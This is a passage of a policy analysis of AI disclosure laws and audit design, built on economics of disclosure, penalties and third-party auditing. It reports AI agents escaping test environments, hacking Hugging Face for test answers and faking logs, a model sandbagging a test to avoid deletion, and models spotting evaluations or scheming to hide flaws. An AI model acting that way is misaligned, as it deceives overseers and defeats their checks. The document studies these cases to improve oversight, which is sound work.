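The researchers assigned the labels in this experiment, so it tests only the unravelling argument's assumptions about readers, not those about how firms choose what to hide. A regulator's staff should read labels better than people recruited online for a 25-minute study. But even the most skilled reader can learn no more from a high label than the odds in the table, and those odds are worst when most products are bad.

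### How a duty to report can discourage testing

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out in 1985 that a duty to publish test results can remove a firm's reason to test. In the earlier example, suppose a developer doesn't yet know whether its model scores 90, 50 or 40. Under a duty to publish, outsiders know that a developer without results hasn't tested, and they treat its model as if it scored 60, the average of the three. Testing would also give the developer 60 on average, so even a small cost is enough to deter it. Without the duty, outsiders suspect a silent developer of hiding a bad result, so it has to test and publish to clear itself.

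Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that less testing isn't always a loss, because firms that may hide bad results test too much. In Dye's case with six developers, an untested developer that runs a test will publish a 90 and hide anything else, for an average of (90 + 54 + 54) / 3 = 66. That is 12 points more than it would get without testing, even if nobody uses the result to make the model safer. In Shavell's analysis, a duty to disclose corrects this, because a seller then tests only when the information makes the product worth more to the buyer. The duty works less well for AI, where a developer would test too little because much of the harm would fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller.

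*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) adds a regulator that can impose fines and bans. The firm in the model divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, so more investigation makes successful development less likely. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. It needs proof of harm to fine the firm but may be able to ban the product without it.

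They find that if the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, the firm has no reason to investigate its product's harm. Suppose the product would earn $100 million. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so investigating can only hurt the firm, which would be fined if it discovered harm. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. The firm could avoid a ban by showing exactly how harmful its product is, but under the efficient rule it would pay a fine of up to the full $100 million and gain nothing. Capping the fine at $60 million would leave the firm $40 million and give it a reason to investigate. That $40 million is an information rent, which the firm keeps at the public's expense because the fine is too low. Each competing firm investigates less than a monopolist would, although together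 they may investigate more.

The result applies best to products that a firm can't easily modify, such as asbestos or lead paint. An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability can often add safeguards and still sell the model, so it has more to gain from looking for dangers than the makers of those products do.

A regulator can avoid this rent by requiring the test as well as the result. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. California's SB 53 is looser. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, developers must describe "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer that tests very little can therefore comply by saying so. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold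 and Llerena (2026) warn that a company has an incentive to skip risk assessments or do them badly if it has to report only what they find and no rule sets a minimum for them.

### Antidepressants in the files and in the journals

Drug companies must give their trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but for decades they could choose which of those results to publish in medical journals. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and looked for each one in the journals.

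| The FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found 94 per cent of them positive, whereas the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51 per cent. The published results also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective, on average, than the FDA's data did. Unravelling failed here largely for the reason Dye gave: doctors didn't know that the 23 unpublished trials existed, so they couldn't treat the missing results as a bad sign.

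Trial registration addresses this problem. Sponsors enter a trial in a public register near its start, so outsiders can later see if its results are missing. Since 2007 US law has also required sponsors of many trials to post their results on the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. But Monique Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and found that sponsors had reported results for 13 per cent on time and 38 per cent at all. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials that were due under stricter rules from 2017. Sponsors had reported 41 per cent on time and 64 per cent at all, and companies did better than universities and hospitals. The law allowed fines of over $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not yet imposed one.

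Journals have become more accurate about unsuccessful trials too. Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals correctly presented seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials, compared with three of 36 in the original study. The reporting law may explain some of the improvement, though journals also began to require trial registration in 2005.

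No AI law creates an equivalent register. New York will register developers, but not the tests they run. If developers had to register their main tests for dangerous abilities before running them, a regulator could count the tests whose results were never reported, as DeVito and colleagues did for drug trials. This rule would be easier to evade for AI tests, because a drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, while a developer can run an informal test in an afternoon and register it only if it likes the result. A register would therefore work best for tests that a regulator requires by name.

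### What three sets of rules require

Lawmakers have mostly settled instead on safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they intend to manage severe risks. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus is emerging on making developers publish these frameworks. The paper lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The frameworks contain plans rather than the results that the unravelling argument concerns, and the laws treat results more cautiously.

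| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework; a report on each released model | Safety framework; a report on each released model | Summaries, where needed to manage risk |
| Confidential | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Full framework; detailed report on each model placed on the market; incident reports |
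| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU's detailed reports give officials more information than the state summaries, which, as Kwon and Casper note, do not include the underlying test data. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. It gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

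Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2026, senators proposed a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### The OpenAI breakout that no state law clearly covered

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of the state definitions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened. In May the company was training research models as agents. Many copies of a model worked on separate tasks, mostly without internet access or any way to contact each other. On 12 May one agent left a note in a shared software store asking others for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related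 outage on 5 July didn't know what it meant.

OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests. From 10 July, agents that were stuck on the tests broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

It may have had no duty to do so. Arnold and Llerena explain that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Three require actual harm, at least an injury. The fourth requires that the model deceive its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and that the episode show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the hack might meet the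 conditions on deception and testing, but considered the last condition the hardest to satisfy because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the public evidence didn't show whether the agents tried to hide what they did. On 10 August an official of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In late August an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which made the case for deception much stronger than it had been when the official spoke. Under the shared definition, a developer or an official has to know how serious an incident was to decide whether the developer must explain its seriousness.

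The state laws ask for little beyond a date and a short summary, so a longer list of categories would not have produced much more information. Arnold and Llerena list what a reader would need to know about this case, including how hard the test environment was to escape, which safeguards OpenAI had switched off, and how long the agents were active before anyone noticed. The deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. It is unclear whether OpenAI "discovered" the breakout in late May, when a team saw the message board, or on 19 July.

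The EU's Code might have worked better. It requires developers to report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, and Kwon and Casper read its duty to report incidents as covering a model's whole life, including before release. But the AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and OpenAI could argue that a research prototype qualifies.

The weeks after the hack looked a little like unravelling. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But disclosure was incomplete. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report that tied OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI also came forward about the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had made it public. When no victim notices an attack, outsiders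 don't know there is anything to disclose, so Dye's result applies again.

The emergency office defends the narrow definition by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That would be a good argument against requiring a long report on every stolen password, but it is weaker against requiring a short notice when a model breaks out of its test environment. Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much the government would learn from an incident, so unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures would all count. Developers would send a brief notice first and a fuller account once they had dealt with the problem, and officials would have the power to investigate. OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened. It has less to lose from a stricter rule than it once did, since the public already knows about its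 worst incident and the rule would also apply to its rivals.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that developers report each dangerous-ability test twice. One result would come from a version of the model that refuses nothing, and the other from the version with its safeguards on. Either result can mislead by itself. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be able to fulfil them once someone gets past the safeguards or steals the model. The two results together suggest what a regulator should allow:

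| | Safeguarded version refuses dangerous requests | Safeguarded version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted version lacks dangerous abilities | Release is probably safe, even as a download | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before the next model |
| Unrestricted version has dangerous abilities | Restricted access may be safe, with strong protection against theft | No release until the safeguards improve |

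In early 2025, few companies reported safety tests of their models both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google reported only on the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models, without saying how often that version refused. Meta gave a single sentence on chemical and biological risks for Llama 3.1. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its V3 model. Government and independent testers mostly tested the safeguarded versions.

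Requiring developers to disclose test results from a version of the model without refusal training is the most useful of the current proposals, because it separates what the model can do from what it has been taught to decline. Otherwise, a developer could present superficial refusal training as evidence that the model is harmless. The tests would cost little extra for a developer that already keeps an unrestricted version for research. The results would still depend on the developer making an honest effort to bring out the model's full abilities, and a low score could mean that it didn't try very hard.

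### Disclosing the choices behind a result

Developers also make judgments that a score alone doesn't show. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, and a developer that counted refusals as failures would report a much less capable model from the same answers. OpenAI also said in the report that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Better measurement can't settle whether releasing it was acceptable.

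Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to publish a standard list of the points in a model's lifecycle where a developer has to make such a judgment. Developers would remain free to choose, but would state what they chose at each point and why. Officials could then compare developers and spot those that regularly differ from the rest. Under the Code, developers are already asked to justify some of their criteria, but they largely decide for themselves which decisions to explain.

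The list of testing choices would take little work to produce and would reveal few secrets, since knowing how OpenAI scores refusals doesn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Its weakness is that lawyers can justify almost any choice in general terms. It would help most where a choice changes a test result, because the regulator could then also ask for the result under the alternative.

### Reporting on AI that does AI research

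A third proposal would have developers disclose how much of their research their own models now do, which no test of a finished model reveals. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers file confidential reports on this with the federal government every quarter. The reports would include figures that an auditor could check and a description of how far humans still oversee the automated work. Developers would report any material change within four business days, the deadline that US securities law sets for many important events at listed companies.

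Anthropic's shifting statements to investors about the acceleration of its research suggest why a regulator might want a fixed reporting schedule. Quarterly figures in a standard form would have shown whether the research had sped up or the company had only changed its description. The weak point of the proposal is the word "material". If developers judge which changes are material, as they do under the state laws, they also decide when the four days start. The regulator would do better to specify which changes count, such as a set increase in the share of experiments that run without human approval.

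### Secrets and security

Each of these reports could do harm if the wrong people read it. A detailed account of what an unrestricted model can do might show attackers which model is worth stealing, and figures on automated research would interest rival developers. Bowen and colleagues therefore suggest that developers give the details to approved government bodies and publish at least whether a model crossed a stated threshold. SB 53 similarly exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public-records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. It also directs officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

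Disclosure harms developers less when reports are filed confidentially, which weakens their best argument against it. But then only a few officials read the reports. Arnold and Llerena observe that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face hack came from outside government, including from employees of rival companies. They also note that some state laws limit how much officials can share of what they learn about internal use. A state emergency office might hold a report that it lacks the expertise to interpret and be barred from showing the report to experts. The FDA had plenty of expertise and held all 74 antidepressant trials in its files, yet doctors continued to rely on journal articles when prescribing.

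Much of the security risk from disclosure is temporary, so a regulator can often ask developers to delay publication rather than keep information secret permanently. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw its agents had exploited, and published a technical report on the whole episode five weeks after first admitting its role. A law could similarly require developers to give the government a full account of every serious incident at once and release a public version by a fixed date. Trade secrets last longer, but a regulator can publish a test result or a date of discovery without revealing how a developer trained its model.

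## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

A developer that must file reports can still lie in them. Whether lying is profitable depends on how often the regulator checks, how often a check finds the lie, and how large the penalty is. Gary Becker set out the underlying idea in 1968, that offenders weigh the punishment against the gain. Heyes's *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000) gives the version that economists apply to polluters, in which a firm obeys a rule if obeying costs no more than the chance of an inspection times the fine.

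### When lying stops paying

Write G for what a developer gains by hiding something, and P for the penalty if the regulator finds out. The audit probability, a, is the chance that the regulator checks a given report. The detection rate, d, is the chance that a check finds a misreport that is there. A developer that lies expects to pay a × d × P, so lying does not pay if

a × d × P ≥ G.

Suppose that:

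- hiding a dangerous ability lets a developer release its model months earlier, which is worth $200 million;
- an audit finds the lie half the time;
- the penalty is $1 billion, and the developer can afford it;
- the developer cares only about its average profit, and keeps the $200 million even if the regulator catches it.

The regulator must then audit at least 200 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 40 per cent of reports. If it audits 30 per cent, a liar pays $150 million on average and still gains $50 million. If the regulator can also take back the $200 million, a liar loses $1.2 billion when caught, and auditing a third of reports is enough.

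With a penalty of $1 million, no audit rate deters lying. Even if the regulator audits every report, a developer that lies expects to pay $500,000 for a gain of $200 million.

A regulator can also raise the penalty and audit less. A $10 billion penalty would deter the same lie with audits of only 4 per cent of reports. Audits cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it, so by Becker's logic the regulator should set the largest possible fine and audit very few reports. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) restates the argument that a regulator whose fine is below the maximum can raise it, cut audits in proportion, and get the same deterrence for less money.

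The penalty should also rise with the seriousness of the lie. Heyes explains that once a firm has decided to break a rule, only the extra penalty for going further affects how far it goes. If the fine is the same for leaving out one bad result as for leaving out ten, it won't deter a developer that has already left out one from leaving out more.

### Fines in New York and the EU

Fines under New York's RAISE Act reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. If the state audits every report and the audits find half of all lies, that fine deters only lies worth up to $500,000 to the developer. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a developer at that threshold takes in $500,000 in about nine hours.

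New York's law may still deter some lies, because a developer that the state exposes could lose customers and investors in addition to paying the fine. If exposure would cost a developer $1 billion, the example works as before. But deterrence depends on the state having the staff to find the lie.

In the EU, The Next Web reports, fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lie worth $200 million and a detection rate of one half, the maximum fine gives these results:

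| Developer's annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of reports to audit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $300 million | No rate is enough |
| $20 billion | $600 million | 67% |
| $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 27% |

The rule starts to work at a turnover of about $13.3 billion. Larger developers probably also gain more from an early release, so the EU still has an advantage over New York, but a smaller one than it appears in the last row.

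Developers respond to the fine they expect, which may be far below the maximum. Heyes cites figures from Connecticut, where regulators knew of about 800 pollution violations in an average year, imposed penalties in 21 cases, and charged $221 on average. Firms also fight large fines. William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said that firms contested four out of five of his decisions in court. In some theories Heyes surveys, a higher fine leads firms to spend more on lawyers and less on obeying the rule.

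Limited liability also limits the penalty, because a regulator can't collect more than the developer's assets. A $1 billion fine deters a company with $300 million in assets little more than a $300 million fine would. Heyes reports evidence that large American companies moved their most environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. An AI developer could avoid large fines the same way, by putting its riskiest training runs in a separate company, unless the law holds the parent liable.

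Armstrong and Sappington explain that when penalties have a low cap, a firm with something to hide keeps some information rent, and the regulator has to limit that rent by changing the terms it offers. Suppose the most a developer can pay is $300 million. If the regulator audits every report and catches half of the lies, a liar expects to pay $150 million, which is $50 million too little to deter lying. The regulator could make up the difference by also making models reported as safe wait a few weeks for review, so that hiding a danger saves less time. Developers whose models really are safe would then bear part of the cost.

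### Which reports to check

Auditing every report wastes money, because some reports are not worth faking. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor who must pay for an audit to see how well a firm's project has done. Without an audit, the firm's payment can't depend on the result it reports, because the firm would always report whichever result let it pay least. So under the best contract, the firm makes a fixed payment without an audit when the project does well, and the investor audits when the firm says it can't pay. A bond works roughly this way, with bankruptcy as the audit.

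*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) applies similar reasoning to a monopoly whose prices depend on the costs it reports. The regulator audits the firm when it says its costs will be high, and orders it to refund customers if its actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. A firm that reports low costs gets a low price, so it has no reason to understate its costs.

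AI regulators should audit the reports that free a developer from an obligation, such as a claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability or that a safeguard would cost too much.

The regulator can save more by auditing at random. Townsend found that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones, because the threat of an audit is often enough to keep a firm honest. Suppose a regulator receives 50 reports a year, developers claim in 40 of them that the model is safe, and each audit costs $2 million. Auditing every report costs $100 million, and auditing only the safety claims costs $80 million. Auditing a random 40 per cent of those claims costs $32 million and, with the numbers in the main example, still deters lying.

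Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits are best under very general conditions, and that the auditor should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Rewards are especially helpful when audits are sometimes wrong. Suppose an audit contradicts 80 per cent of false claims of safety but also 20 per cent of true ones. The regulator fines a developer $400 million if the audit contradicts its claim, and grants it relief worth $100 million, such as a faster release, if the audit supports the claim. On average, an honest developer breaks even on each audit and a dishonest one loses $300 million.

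Armstrong and Sappington show that even a poor audit can remove all the profit a firm gains from its private information, if the regulator can set unlimited rewards and fines and the firm doesn't mind risk. Neither condition is realistic for AI. Few boards, for example, would accept a one in five chance of losing $400 million after telling the truth.

Random audits also require commitment. If the scheme works and every developer reports honestly, auditors will find no false reports, and a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for the audits. Once developers expect the audits to stop, they have an incentive to lie again. A law can prevent this by fixing the audit rate in advance and having officials choose which reports to audit by lot.

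A regulator with only enough staff to check a few developers may also need to make lying less profitable. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study how to divide a good among several people who all want as much as possible, when the person dividing it can verify only some of their claims. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with deliberate departures from the ideal shares. An AI regulator with one testing team might similarly give every developer somewhat less freedom than the developer's report would justify.

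### Checking past offenders more often

Connecticut's figures are puzzling because American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though the fines they could expect were far smaller than the cost of obeying. In 1988, Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which a regulator with a small budget sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group. The regulator moves a firm from the lenient group to the strict one if it catches the firm breaking the rules, and may move it back if it later finds the firm obeying them.

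Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, put numbers on this:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |

In the strict group the expected fine is 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate rather than spend 200 on complying. But a firm that complies has a 90 per cent chance of release to the lenient group if it is inspected, which makes its overall chance 45 per cent. If the firm values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, being in the lenient group is worth about 277 more to it than being in the strict one. A 45 per cent chance of gaining that next period is worth about 112 today. This reduces the net cost of complying to about 88, which is less than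 the expected fine, so the firm complies.

When 114 American students played this game for money, they responded in the predicted direction but less sharply than predicted. In theory, students in the strict group should never have violated, but they did so 37 per cent of the time. When the experimenters cut the chance of release to 10 per cent, students should in theory always have violated, but they did so only 49 per cent of the time.

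Harrington's scheme gets some compliance from a budget that would otherwise get none, but with these numbers a firm still violates 69 per cent of the time, whenever it is in the lenient group. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but it isn't for a hidden ability that could cause a catastrophe. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also found that the result may not hold if the regulator doesn't know firms' compliance costs, as is usual in AI.

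Joseph Greenberg proposed a harsher version in 1984, with a third group that habitual offenders can never leave. This greatly reduces violations if inspectors never make mistakes, but Cason and Gangadharan point out that every firm eventually ends up in the third group if inspectors sometimes accuse innocent firms.

### A smaller fine for owning up

A regulator can also save on audits by getting offenders to confess. A developer that has already broken a rule expects to pay a × d × P if it stays quiet. It will confess if the fine for doing so, r, is no higher:

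r ≤ a × d × P.

If the regulator audits 40 per cent of reports, audits detect half of violations and the penalty is $1 billion, a developer that hides a violation expects to pay $200 million. This is the highest fine for confessing that will still produce a confession. Kaplow and Shavell proved that a fine set at this level leaves deterrence unchanged, because a developer deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay the same whether or not it later confesses. But the regulator no longer has to audit those who confess. If 10 of 50 developers break a rule and admit it, auditing 40 per cent of the other 40 takes 16 audits instead of 20.

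A full amnesty would be a mistake. Even if the fine for confessing were $50 million, a developer could break a rule to gain $200 million, confess, and keep $150 million. The discount for confessing should depend on the chance of getting caught, so a regulator that rarely catches anyone has to offer a very low fine to developers who confess, which deters very little.

Early confessions can also limit the harm. In Heyes's example, if the fine for an oil spill is too heavy, a tanker's captain may keep quiet and hope that nobody traces the oil to the ship, which delays the clean-up. A developer whose model has broken out of its test environment faces a similar choice, and other companies may need the warning within hours.

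The EPA has tried this. Its Audit Policy reduces punitive fines for firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from these firms, and the results suggest this was justified. In an earlier working paper, however, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a history of problems.

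Most of the violations firms disclosed under the policy were minor. Compared with the violations inspectors found, they more often concerned reporting and less often concerned emissions. This is roughly what the formula predicts if firms get a similar discount for every violation, because the violations that are most profitable to hide need the largest discount or the highest risk of discovery. An AI regulator that adopted a similar policy should expect prompt notices of missed deadlines, but shouldn't take them as evidence that developers are also disclosing more serious violations.

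### When the model recognises the test

The detection rate is the weakest part of the formula for AI, because nobody has measured it for frontier models. The main example assumed that an audit finds half of all lies. A lack of known violations isn't evidence of a high detection rate. Heyes cites a 1979 US government report on factories and other sources of air pollution that officials had classed as fully compliant with the limits. The report estimated that only 3 per cent of them actually complied.

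AI audits are also difficult because the model can react to the test. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien collects evidence that frontier models can often tell tests from real use, and that some behave differently as a result. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model received a chemistry test along with a note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted wrong ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 per cent. The problem has persisted in newer models. In its November 2026 report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test.

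Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work out what this does to an audit. They imagine a coding model that a company runs through 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times, provided it passes them all. A model that wrote insecure code at random 1 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. They then consider a model that pursues a goal of its own, and wants to insert as many security flaws as it can in real use:

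- If it can't tell tests from real use, its best strategy is to insert a flaw about once in 1,000 tasks. It has a 37 per cent chance of passing and then inserts about ten flaws.
- If it can always tell them apart, it behaves perfectly in every test and inserts a flaw in every real task.
- If real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign, such as access to live customer accounts, it may be best for the model to behave well until it sees one. It then passes every test, and adding more tests doesn't help.

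Kovařík and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch to a cleaner mode during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the software by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. More tests of the original kind would not have exposed it. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in real use, or to make tests so realistic that a model can't distinguish them from real use.

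The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software, so the company knew what it was hiding, but an AI developer may not know that its model is underperforming in tests. A penalty for lying can't deter a developer from reporting a wrong result that it believes. The regulator would have to penalise careless testing instead, or the harm itself.

With a lie worth $200 million, a lower detection rate changes the main example as follows:

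| Detection rate | Reports to audit if the penalty is $1 billion | Penalty needed if the regulator audits 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $1 billion |
| 25% | 80% | $2 billion |
| 20% | 100% | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | No rate is enough | $5 billion |
| 5% | No rate is enough | $10 billion |

The EU's maximum fine would reach the $10 billion in the last row, where the detection rate is 5 per cent, only for a developer with a turnover of more than $330 billion.

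Raising the penalty can also lower the detection rate. Heyes describes firms that invest in "uninspectability", for example by adding clean but useless equipment to a plant so that inspectors are less likely to find the dirty part. In his theory, higher fines and more frequent inspections encourage this, while more thorough inspections discourage it. Suppose a regulator doubles the penalty to $2 billion, and developers respond by keeping fewer records, which cuts the detection rate from 50 to 20 per cent. If 40 per cent of reports are audited, a liar's expected penalty falls from $200 million to $160 million, which makes lying profitable again.

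Heyes concludes that regulators should inspect less often and more thoroughly than the standard theory suggests. This argument is even stronger for AI, because repeating a test that the model recognises adds no information. An AI regulator with money for twenty quick audits or five deep ones should usually choose the five deep ones, as long as it still picks some developers at random. How deep an audit can go depends on who carries it out and what the developer lets them see.

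### What the European Commission can do

The EU has the strongest enforcement powers of the governments discussed here. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers (Article 91 of the AI Act), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93), as Martino Lena sets out. The Act also lets it fine a developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. Without such fines, a developer with something to hide could turn the auditors away.

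This sequence resembles Baron and Besanko's scheme, since officials can read the documents and then test the models whose documents leave doubts. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate any particular share of models, so developers have to guess the audit rate. A cautious developer may guess high, but one that sees a year pass without an evaluation will probably guess low.

The Commission's first big cases may come from disclosures rather than audits. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, after both companies disclosed breakouts by their AI agents. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

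If the Commission imposes fines, it could use Kaplow and Shavell's formula as a guide to their size. A heavy fine for an incident that a developer reported voluntarily would discourage other developers from reporting. If a developer that stays silent has a one in five chance of being caught, one that reports should pay at most a fifth of what the silent developer would pay if caught. OpenAI has a weaker claim to this discount for the Hugging Face attack, because discovery was much more likely once the victim had announced the intrusion.

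## Choosing who audits, who pays them and what they may see

The audit-rate formula assumes that an auditor who finds a lie will report it. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $2 million a year from a developer, and values each year's profit at 90 per cent of the previous year's. If an unfavourable report would lose it the client, honesty would cost it $18 million in future profits. If a false report has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light, exposure would have to cost the auditor $180 million to keep it honest, and few small testing companies are worth that much.

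A developer that chooses its own auditor can get a favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors independently has a 30 per cent chance of passing a borderline model. A developer assigned one of them at random passes 30 per cent of the time. If it can instead consult all five in private and publish only the best result, it passes 83 per cent of the time.

Supporters of private auditing reply that auditors have reputations to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But Andersen approved the books despite having one of the best reputations in accounting, while Enron was paying it about $52 million a year for auditing and consulting.

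### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from industrial plants in India. In 1996 the High Court in the state of Gujarat ordered plants that could pollute heavily to hire outside auditors. The auditors measured each plant's air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. By 2009 the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full audit cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

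Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 plants in two cities. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
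- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen, but not when.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

The researchers also back-checked plants under the old rules, which showed how much their auditors were hiding. According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, auditors reported that 7 per cent of those plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of the plants just below the limit, where only 19 per cent belonged.

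Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audit reports falsely showed pollution below the limit. The new system cut this to about 6 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the board mainly reserved closure for extreme polluters.

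In another part of the experiment, retired officials raised the number of government inspections at some plants from two to four a year. They cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. In a 2018 paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, they added that the board was already aiming its own inspections at the worst polluters, so extra visits to randomly chosen plants found less.

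The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and supervised all at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect. It still persuaded the board, which has required auditors to be assigned at random since 2015 (J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*).

### What would work with a handful of developers

Paying auditors from a central pool should be the easiest feature to copy, since it works as well with five developers as with 473 factories. A regulator could charge each frontier developer a levy and pay the auditors from it, setting their fees high enough to cover a full audit.

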